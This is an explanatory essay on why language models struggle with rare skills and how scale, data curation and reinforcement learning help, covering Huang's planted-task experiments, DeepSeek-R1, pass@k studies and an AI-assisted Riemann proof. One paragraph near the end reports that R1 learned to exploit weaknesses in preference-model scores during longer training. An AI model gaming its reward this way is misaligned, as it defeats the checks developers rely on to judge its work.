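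Suppose the jth feature of each of two tasks has strength 1/j² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), and a feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the data. The common task makes up 99% of the data and the rare task 1%. The common task's first feature has a utility of 0.99, its ninth 0.99/81 = 0.0122, and its tenth 0.99/100 = 0.0099. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01, so it ranks tenth. A network of width 9 learns none of the rare task, and one of width 10 learns its first feature. If the rare task makes up 4% of the data, its first feature has a utility of 0.04 and ranks fifth, behind the common task's first four (0.96, 0.24, 0.107 and 0.06).

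| Feature of the rare task | Width needed if the task is 1% of the data | Width needed if it is 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 21 | 11 |
| Third | 32 | 17 |

At width 9, the network uses the last of its nine places for a ninth refinement of the common task, which adds very little, and has no place left for the rare task. This allocation gives the lowest average loss, so further training doesn't change it. The network could learn the rare task if it were trained on that task alone.

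The rule also implies that a model can learn part of a rare task. Each of Michaud's pieces is learned entirely or not at all, but here a network of width 10 learns only the rare task's strongest feature. If expert judgement works like this, a model would first learn its most obvious features, such as the standard objections in a field, and learn the finer ones much later. A complex task also needs more width than a simple task of the same frequency, because its strength is spread over many features.

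Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, and the losses closely matched the rule. The tasks that hadn't fitted stayed unlearned even when they trained for a million steps instead of 100,000. When they varied complexity as well as frequency, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking rule describes the result of training but doesn't explain how a wide network learns from such rare examples. Training changes a network in small steps, each along the gradient, the direction that most reduces the error on the current batch of data. Most batches contain few or no rare examples, so most steps mainly improve performance on common tasks.

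The simplest case is a network with one neuron and two tasks. Think of the neuron as an arrow that can point at the common task, at the rare one or somewhere in between. An example of the rare task turns the arrow slightly towards it, and each common example turns it back. When the arrow is nearly aligned with the common task, its angle from that task shrinks by a constant fraction at every common step. After G such steps, the share of the angle that remains is about

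e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of a training step. With η at 0.01, about 82% survives 10 common steps, but only 14% survives 100. By the time the next rare example arrives, the network has lost most of what the previous one taught it. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget" loop. With two neurons, one can settle on each task, and the rare task survives.

Wider networks escape the loop because they learn the common tasks more completely, which weakens the gradient from those tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that this gradient can't exceed twice the square root of the remaining error multiplied by the largest common utility. A wide network soon has nearly all the useful features of the common tasks, so their gradient seldom disturbs what it has learned about the rare one.

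A rare feature survives exactly when its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network has kept. In the example above, the weakest common feature at width 9 has a utility of 0.0122, so it displaces the rare feature, whose utility is 0.01. At width 10, the common feature that would take the last place has a utility of only 0.0099, so the rare feature stays.

The researchers then tested the effect of forgetting separately from that of frequency. They withheld examples of the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied the missing examples in a single batch, so the total number stayed the same. Longer gaps reduced performance at every network width, but far more in narrow networks. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

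### Made-up tasks in OLMo's training text

Huang and colleagues next tried the idea on language models. They used OLMo, an openly documented family of models, and Dolma, its public training corpus. They trained models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text, with two artificial tasks mixed in.

For each task, the researchers picked 100 random tokens from the vocabulary and gave each one a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example in the comparison task has two of these tokens, then a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means "true". In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and they trained on half and tested on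 the other half. Because the words are unrelated to their numbers, a model can do well on new pairs only by working out the hidden order or the arithmetic from the examples.

They report planting examples at frequencies from 7.8 × 10^-3 down to 2.4 × 10^-8, or roughly from 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. For the comparison task, a batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. One example every ten batches is then 2.4 × 10^-8 examples per token, which matches the low end of their range. The high end doesn't match, because 1,000 examples per batch would be only 2.4 × 10^-4 per token. A frequency of 7.8 × 10^-3 would require about 33,000 examples per batch, but each sequence had room for only one, at its start. The count per batch is therefore the safer guide to the high end.

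Even the rarest setting included a fairly large number of examples. Training on the comparison task lasted about 50,000 batches, so one example every ten batches comes to about 5,000 examples, enough to show each training pair once on average. At one example per batch, a model would see each pair about ten times.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and also did well on unseen pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies went through grokking, a delayed switch from memorising examples to applying the general rule. For the comparison task, the researchers found a direction inside a trained model that represented the hidden order of the words. Changing the model's state along that direction changed its answer as predicted 96% of the time, which is good evidence that the model had learned the order and was using it.

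The effect of model size depended on how often the task appeared. At about 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes reached similar task losses once they were equally good at predicting ordinary text, though larger models got there faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another, and their task loss levelled off. A small model therefore mostly needs more training to learn a moderately frequent task, but for a rarer task, more training on the same mixture may never be enough.

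The researchers also repeated the test with larger gaps between examples, keeping the overall frequency the same. They planted one comparison example in every batch, or 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Small gaps made almost no difference, but larger ones led to a higher task loss. How well a model learns a task therefore depends on more than how often the task appears. This may be one reason to put specialised text into mid-training, since fewer updates follow that could erase what the model learned from it, though the experiment didn't test that.

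To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues examined gradients in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They used all 10,000 pairs to compute the direction that would most improve performance on the task. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each training batch's gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | What the gradients showed |
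| --- | --- |
| 20 million parameters | The whole batch's similarity swung wildly, even when the batch contained task examples. Ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09. |
| 300 million parameters | The whole batch had a similarity of 0.04 ± 0.04 when it contained task examples. |
| 1 billion parameters | The whole batch had a similarity of 0.08 ± 0.02 when it contained task examples. Ordinary text alone had about 0.00008 ± 0.02. |

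In the smallest of these models, ordinary text kept changing the same neurons along the direction that mattered for the task, in effect at random. In the largest, ordinary text caused almost no change along that direction on average, while the planted examples pushed the neurons along it slightly but steadily. Some of this difference is expected from size alone, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. That may be part of how size helps, but it makes the measurements weaker evidence for the explanation that common tasks are finished first. A more direct test would remove the interference from a small model and see whether it then learns the rare task.

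Huang and colleagues present their account as one explanation among several. A larger model can also represent more complicated functions and needs fewer examples to learn. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions an MIT team's explanation that larger models do better because of how they pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. These explanations are compatible, and all of them imply that scale helps. The planted tasks add the clearest evidence so far that scale helps with rarity itself, because the researchers changed how often a task appeared and nothing else about it.

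### A larger model or more examples

The same experiments also support curation. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a task might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's frequency from 1% to 4% halved the width at which the network started to learn it. They didn't compare the efficiency of the two methods in their language models, but an earlier study gives some idea of it.

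Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. Together the biographies made up a sizeable share of the mixture, but each one was rare because there were hundreds of thousands of them. When their share was below a certain threshold, models memorised almost nothing. With 320,000 biographies making up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still scored close to zero after training on each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this much as Huang and colleagues do, arguing that training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever lowers the loss most. They found a similar threshold for calculating the slope between two points, so the effect isn't confined to facts.

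They also found that the lowest frequency at which a model learned a biography fell as about 1/N^1.15, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. But training that model on the same text takes about ten times the compute. Showing a small collection of documents 14 times as often adds almost no compute, as long as the collection remains a tiny part of the corpus. For a skill already in the text, adjusting the data mixture therefore looks much more efficient than enlarging the model.

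In one of their experiments, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers removed half of them and gave the rest the same total space in the training data, the model's accuracy over the original set rose to 37%. Keeping 56% of them raised it to nearly 40%, but at 62.5% accuracy fell to almost zero again because each biography had become too rare. Developers with limited training tokens may therefore do better to cover a few skills thoroughly than to include a little of everything.

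Repeating documents is also different from adding new ones. Each time Gu's models saw an invented biography, its sentences were in a new order and often reworded. Huang's experiments did repeat the more frequent examples, but the 5,000 training pairs covered half of all possible questions in the task. Thirty essays by one philosopher cover a tiny part of philosophical judgement. A model that sees them a thousand times might memorize their arguments without getting better at judging new ones.

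### How rare expert reasoning might be

Whether any of this matters for expert reasoning depends on how rare such reasoning is in real training data. Nobody seems to have counted, but we can roughly estimate it for a small field, say a few hundred people working on one branch of philosophy or one kind of alignment problem. The table, whose inputs are all guesses, assumes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that contains each of the field's documents exactly once. It counts only passages that show an expert's reasoning, such as a reason for giving up an approach, and leaves out summaries and finished results.

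| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers, essays and long posts | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens in each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that shows the reasoning | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Tokens of visible reasoning | 200,000 | 2.5 million | 40 million |
| Share of the corpus | 1.3 × 10^-8 | 1.7 × 10^-7 | 2.7 × 10^-6 |
| Passages, at 500 tokens each | 400 | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| Passages per token of the corpus | 2.7 × 10^-11 | 3.3 × 10^-10 | 5.3 × 10^-9 |

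For comparison, Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, or 6,000 times the middle estimate.

The middle estimate is one passage in every 3 billion tokens. Huang's rarest setting had one example in every 42 million, about 70 times as often, and even at the high estimate, passages are four or five times rarer than that. The gap disappears when measured by share of tokens, because a planted example takes up only four tokens and a passage takes up 500. Neither measure is quite right, because a page of reasoning is more informative than three words, but the expert's judgement may affect only a few of its tokens.

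These figures don't show that the largest models fail to learn such skills. The biggest open model in Li's study has roughly 340 times as many parameters as the largest one Huang and colleagues trained. If the trend Gu and colleagues measured held at that size, the increase would lower the threshold about 800-fold, more than enough to close the 70-fold gap. But that trend comes from small models learning biographies. Each biography also has only five facts, whereas judgement in a field probably has a great many weak features, most of them far down the ranking. A very large model seems more likely to learn some of the skill from pretraining than all or none of it.

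By the same estimate, raising the middle case to one passage per 4.2 million tokens, the rate at which Huang's smaller models started to fall behind, would take about 3.6 million passages. These would fit easily, since they would take up 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of the corpus. But the field has produced only 5,000 passages, so the model would have to see each one more than 700 times. Developers could ask a model to paraphrase them, but this would vary the wording without adding new judgements. Only more writing by experts, or some other source of practice, can supply the different examples that a small field lacks.

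Huang's experiments leave this range largely unexplored. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study larger models or models trained for unusually long, and that they chose frequencies comparable to those of tasks OLMo learns from ordinary text, so extremely rare tasks might behave differently. Their tasks were also artificial, which limits the comparison with expert reasoning. The planted examples were clean and uniform, and each included the right answer, which makes them easier to learn from than an essay. But secret numbers for random words have almost nothing in common with the rest of the text, so a model had to learn their order from the planted examples alone. It might learn some of a philosopher's way of testing an argument from other text, because lawyers, mathematicians and people quarrelling on forums do much the same thing.

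### Skills that appear nowhere in the text

A skill that nobody wrote down has a frequency of zero, so the ranking rule gives each of its features a utility of 0 × λ = 0, however strong the feature is. A wider network has room for features of lower utility, but the rule doesn't favor these features over any other useless ones. Reweighting also fails, because multiplying a frequency of zero leaves it at zero. The theory of Michaud and colleagues also implies that the skill won't be learned, because training never supplies the required number of examples.

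This argument assumes that the tasks have no features in common, as in Huang's simple network. If several tasks share a feature, its utility is the sum of its utilities in all of them. A model may therefore learn a feature that an unwritten skill needs because that feature is very useful elsewhere. The biologist left no record of why she stopped her experiment, but a model could learn most of what her decision required from the many texts about control groups, drifting measurements and broken incubators.

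A network can have the parts of a skill without being able to use them together. In Huang's simple network, each task has its own output layer, which learns only from examples of that task. Without any examples, the network would give useless answers even if the shared layer contained every feature the task needs. A few examples might then be enough to connect those features to the output, which would look like elicitation. Language models have no separate output layer for each task, so they may sometimes combine skills without any examples of the combination.

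In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how language models acquire combined skills. They built 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. They tested saved checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families trained on different data. The models acquired the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it reached the threshold before one of its parts, and in three it did so before both.

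This moderately supports the view that rare skills grow out of common ones. Models trained on different mixtures of text built up similar skills in a similar order, and few people would write down many of the composite tasks as exercises. However, Liu and colleagues didn't check how often the combinations occurred in the training text, so the models may have seen them there. Accuracy on composite tasks that involved reversing a word also usually stayed at zero throughout the training they examined.

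They also tried to predict the learning curve of each composite task from tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions were good when based on other composite tasks, but had larger errors for every model when based only on simple ones. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts don't account for and that a model also has to learn, perhaps a general ability to chain steps together.

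The chains in these experiments had two or three steps, each with a definite answer. Deciding whether to abandon an experiment involves many more considerations, and the hard part is weighing them. A model could learn from ordinary text that incubators fail, controls drift and month-long experiments are expensive, without learning how odd a curve has to look on day two before stopping is the better choice. If that weighting isn't in the text and can't be inferred from it, the model has to learn it from a record that somebody makes or from trying such decisions and getting feedback on the outcomes.

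## Reasoning learned from checkable answers

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by giving a base model problems with known answers and rewarding it for getting them right, without showing it any worked solutions. During training, the model went from solving about one in six problems in a hard mathematics competition to more than three in four. It also started to check its work and go back when an approach failed. If this method works for expert skills in general, developers won't need to collect expert reasoning traces.

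### Sixteen attempts at every question

DeepSeek explains the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They asked the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, but gave it no advice on how to reason. Each training step then went as follows:

1. The training program picks 32 questions, for example from mathematics or programming competitions.
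2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question.
3. An automatic checker scores the final answer or program in every attempt. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but the checker ignores what the reasoning says.
4. The program compares each attempt's score with the average for the 16 attempts at that question.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that every token of an above-average attempt becomes more likely, and every token of a below-average attempt becomes less likely.

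The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, A_i. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, then

A_i = (r_i − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, leaving aside the reward for format.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
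| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from it.

DeepSeek calls this algorithm group relative policy optimization. It also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek ran it for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

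The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when they sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's.

The model's responses also grew much longer during training, and it increasingly reviewed its own steps and tried alternative solutions. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one algebra problem, it squared an equation twice, got a messy polynomial, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation.

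The model was not directly rewarded for checking its work, but the reward could still encourage checking. Suppose the model makes a mistake, rereads its work, finds the mistake and reaches the right answer. Step 5 then makes the whole attempt more likely, including the decision to reread. A reward for the final result can therefore improve intermediate choices that nobody has described or could describe. If the biologist from the first section could run thousands of experiments and learn immediately how each turned out, the same method might teach a model when to stop an experiment.

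DeepSeek's researchers argue that human examples can limit a model because written solutions often leave out the moments of reflection and checking, which is another case of the expert blind spot. They did use examples for the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, mainly to make its reasoning more readable. People and another model rewrote several thousand of R1-Zero's solutions in a more natural style. After training on these, an early version of R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME. More training, including more reinforcement learning, brought the final R1 to 79.8%.

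### Habits the base model already had

R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining text was rich in mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The researchers think this let the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

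Correct attempts can't be too rare if training is to reinforce them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct one. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, only about one group in 62,500 will, and training will hardly ever have a success to reinforce.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated what a base model must already have to improve through reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen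 solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

The researchers then searched the models' answers for four habits:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four habits before any reinforcement learning, far more often than the small Llama did. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, more than 20 times Qwen's size. The large Llama showed the habits more often overall than the small one, but still rarely backtracked. Scale therefore helped, but less than whatever differed between the two companies' training.

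To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the small Llama on Countdown solutions that showed them, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After this priming, reinforcement learning brought Llama to Qwen's level or beyond. Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30–35%, so length alone didn't explain the gain. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened the more useful ones, checking and backtracking, and weakened the other two.

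Priming on Countdown solutions might have taught Llama something specific to Countdown, so the researchers also tried more general text. Checking and backtracking were uncommon even in web pages selected for mathematics. The researchers searched one collection of such pages for documents that contained the habits, and had another model rewrite these as questions with reasoning and answers. After Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of this text, reinforcement learning improved Llama about as much as it improved Qwen. Training on the same amount of mathematical text without the habits made little difference.

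This experiment supports curation, since Llama needed selected data before it could learn well by trial and error. But that data was easy to produce, because no expert had to write it and the examples didn't even have to be right. The four habits are also useful for almost any problem, and people show them in many kinds of writing. By contrast, the biologist's sense of how odd a curve has to look belongs to one field, and another model could not write examples of it unless it already had that sense. Gandhi and colleagues leave open which habits matter for tasks such as programming or creative writing.

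### How many problems a model can solve in many tries

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what already works now and then, perhaps it adds no new ability at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training by pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

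pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice researchers don't know p. They sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often k attempts drawn from the n would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 ways to draw three attempts and 56 ways to draw three wrong ones. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

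Training can improve a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem (k = 1) but lower its score when it gets many (large k). On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it might solve the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solve the harder one.

| Attempts allowed | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
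| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Correct at first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
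| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also listed which of the 30 AIME problems each model could solve given many attempts. The base model solved 23, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 after, and 19 of those 20 were among the original 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have generated them itself.

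Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could judge the reasoning for six AIME problems that the base model had seldom solved, and they found at least one valid solution to five of them. In one problem, about the possessions of 900 townspeople, the base model arrives at a negative number of people, identifies the mistake, tries again, reaches a contradiction, and gets the right answer on its third try. The base model could therefore already backtrack, though the researchers picked this example from 2,048 attempts.

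For these models, there is strong evidence that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but weaker evidence that it destroys abilities. The loss at 256 attempts was less than one percentage point after 150 steps. With some other algorithms, and on an easier test called MATH500, the trained model was slightly ahead at that stage. In the longer run, first-attempt accuracy rose between steps 150 and 450 by 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so much of the later training seems to have gone into learning particular problems.

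Yue and colleagues got a different result when they tested distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Qwen model trained on R1's long solutions beat its base model at every k they tested. They argue that examples can teach a model ways of reasoning that its own attempts never reach.

A high pass@k is also much less useful when nobody can tell which attempt is right. A programmer with a set of tests can let a model try 256 times and keep the version that passes, but a scientist who receives 256 suggestions for the next experiment, one of them excellent, still has to find it. When results are hard to check, an expert is useful mostly for being reliable on the first attempt, so training that only made a latent skill reliable would still be valuable.

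### Reinforcement learning beyond the base model

In an essay on reasoning models, the research group Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, at a time when leading companies were spending tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, and called for better exploration methods. Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than repeat what the base model does.

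Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, classified solutions to Countdown puzzles by their structure, such as A/B + C (for example, 8/4 + 3). They removed every training puzzle built on A/B + C, including longer puzzles that extended it. The base model could write expressions of this form, but very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to use the missing structure. Models trained only on puzzles with three or four numbers also solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles, given 32 attempts.

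Some structures stayed difficult. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to start dividing A before it has worked out the divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used division structures of this kind, compared with 88% when it used structures that split the four numbers into two pairs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 80% and 91%, so size narrowed the gap.

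Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, asked whether there is a depth of reasoning at which reinforcement learning stops working. They generated logic puzzles with invented words, in which the model has to find which of several statements follows from a list of facts and rules. The depth D is the number of layers of inference between the facts and the conclusion. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy followed a power law:

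T is proportional to D^γ

For puzzles with only "if-then" rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. For puzzles that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", γ was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much training. Even so, the experiments showed no ceiling over the depths tested.

Training on the richest logic also improved average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 percentage points. These gains kept growing with more training, while those from simpler logic levelled off early. This benefit from breadth is what we would expect from Amodei's comparison with GPT-2, although invented logic puzzles are still far from laboratory judgement. A curriculum, which introduces harder problems gradually, made the training more efficient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity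 in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

These results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Park's base model could do the arithmetic operations and write the missing structure, but it hardly ever used that structure when it was needed. Its gain could be called a new skill or a very weak skill made strong. Either way, the model learned the components in pretraining and got better at using them through practice. It is hard to say more about ordinary models because their pretraining text is too large to search for every relevant example, so researchers have also trained models from scratch on text that they control completely.

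### The Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026 models had moved from competition problems to famous open ones. In September OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the announcement led to a dispute about credit. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate.

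The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library endorsed it the next day.

Alpöge's own announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes at length in *Re: Riemann*, best describes who did what. As a student, he had planned to work on the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. In the joint work, he chose to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simpler "toy setting", then found the right situation to carry them over to. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". MoveTheNeedle.news adds that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

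In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, stresses that the collaboration lasted months and thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the view that his guidance was important, but it can't show that the guidance was necessary. Showing that would take a serious attempt without him or someone like him.

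Marcus also calls the proof inelegant because it runs to 250,000 pages, a figure that Harrison Dupré repeats. According to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that this figure was a joke. He also admitted that the code contains a lot of rubbish, but pointed out that it compiles.

None of these accounts describes how Anthropic trained the model, including whether it practised on formal proofs, how much reinforcement learning it had, or whether mathematicians wrote solutions for it. So we can't tell from the proof whether the model's success came from size, curated data or trial and error. But the proof is strong evidence against the idea that a model can only retrace reasoning that experts have already written down, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before.

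Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, who expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test". This is a reasonable guess given R1-Zero and what followed, but it assumes that the results came mostly from training against automatic checks, which the public record doesn't confirm.

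### What counts as checkable, and who picks the problem

People can extend the range of things a computer can check. DeepSeek's researchers left proofs out of R1's mathematics questions because it was hard to tell whether a proof was correct. The proof language Lean removes that difficulty for any proof that someone can write in it. People had to build the language and its library first, so part of the human effort went into making answers checkable instead of recording how experts reach them. In a field that can be formalized, this may be a much better use of effort, because one checker can score any number of attempts.

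An Epoch AI essay from the early days of reasoning models named two conditions for this kind of training to succeed: the pretraining text has to contain plenty of relevant information, and solutions have to be easy to check. On that basis, it gave roughly a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems on its own. The Riemann proof came a year before that deadline, although a mathematician guided it. Video editing is the essay's example of a skill that meets neither condition. Software manuals are easy to find online, but an editor's feel for a good cut arguably isn't written down anywhere usable, and a person has to spend time judging each cut.

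The essay suggests that training could also extend to some work that has no formal check, with another model acting as the judge wherever quality is easy to recognize. Its example is a 1975 paper by the philosopher Paul Grice, whose argument philosophers widely regard as strong. But that verdict followed decades of discussion, and training needs verdicts on thousands of new arguments, many of them bad but convincing. DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained R1 on ordinary requests for help and advice. It scored the responses with models trained on preferences, and longer training against those scores led R1 to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. DeepSeek therefore used the scores only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

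Mathematical research also involves choosing what to work on. The Riemann hypothesis is unusual because mathematicians had agreed on its importance for more than a century and there was a $1 million prize for solving it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to work out whether the question was worth asking. Choices within the search, such as which simpler setting to study, are closer to research taste, and Alpöge made at least some of the most important ones. Still, a correct proof eventually shows that such a choice was good, so a model could in principle learn to make these choices by practicing on many theorems.

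No such test exists for choosing between problems. Lean can confirm that a theorem is proved, but not whether anyone will use it or whether it will open up a field. Someone could reward a model for choosing research projects that turn out well, but the results would come slowly. DeepSeek's method used about 5.3 million scored attempts. If each attempt were a month-long experiment like the biologist's, running them one after another would take more than 440,000 years.

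## How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does occasionally, so its results depend on what the model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much the model has to see. They trained small models from scratch on program-generated text, so they controlled how much of each kind of reasoning the text contained.

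### Word problems with known steps

The program first draws a dependency graph, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities determine which others. It then fills in numbers and turns the graph into a story about animals in zoos, schools in cities or films at festivals. A problem's depth is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Here is one of the school problems, shortened and reworded:

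> Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools, and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools in total. Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. Evervale has as many elementary schools as its own high schools and Westhaven's medical schools combined. Evervale has 22 schools. How many are high schools?

The solution runs:

1. Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools.
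2. Brightford therefore has 8 medical schools, and Evervale has 2 × 8 = 16.
3. If Evervale has x high schools, it has x + 2 elementary schools.
4. So x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, and x = 2.

The model has to infer that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, because the problem doesn't include this fact. A second program checks that each step of the model's solution uses the right earlier quantities and gets the right number. An attempt counts as correct only if every required step and the final answer are right. A model that only guesses the answer, 2, scores nothing, so lucky guesses don't complicate pass@k as they do on competition problems.

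The models had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of these problems. Reinforcement learning then used about 200,000 more.

### Just beyond the training range

To test depth, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each new problem, it solved nearly all of those in that range, some of those with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. They then ran reinforcement learning separately on four ranges of depth.

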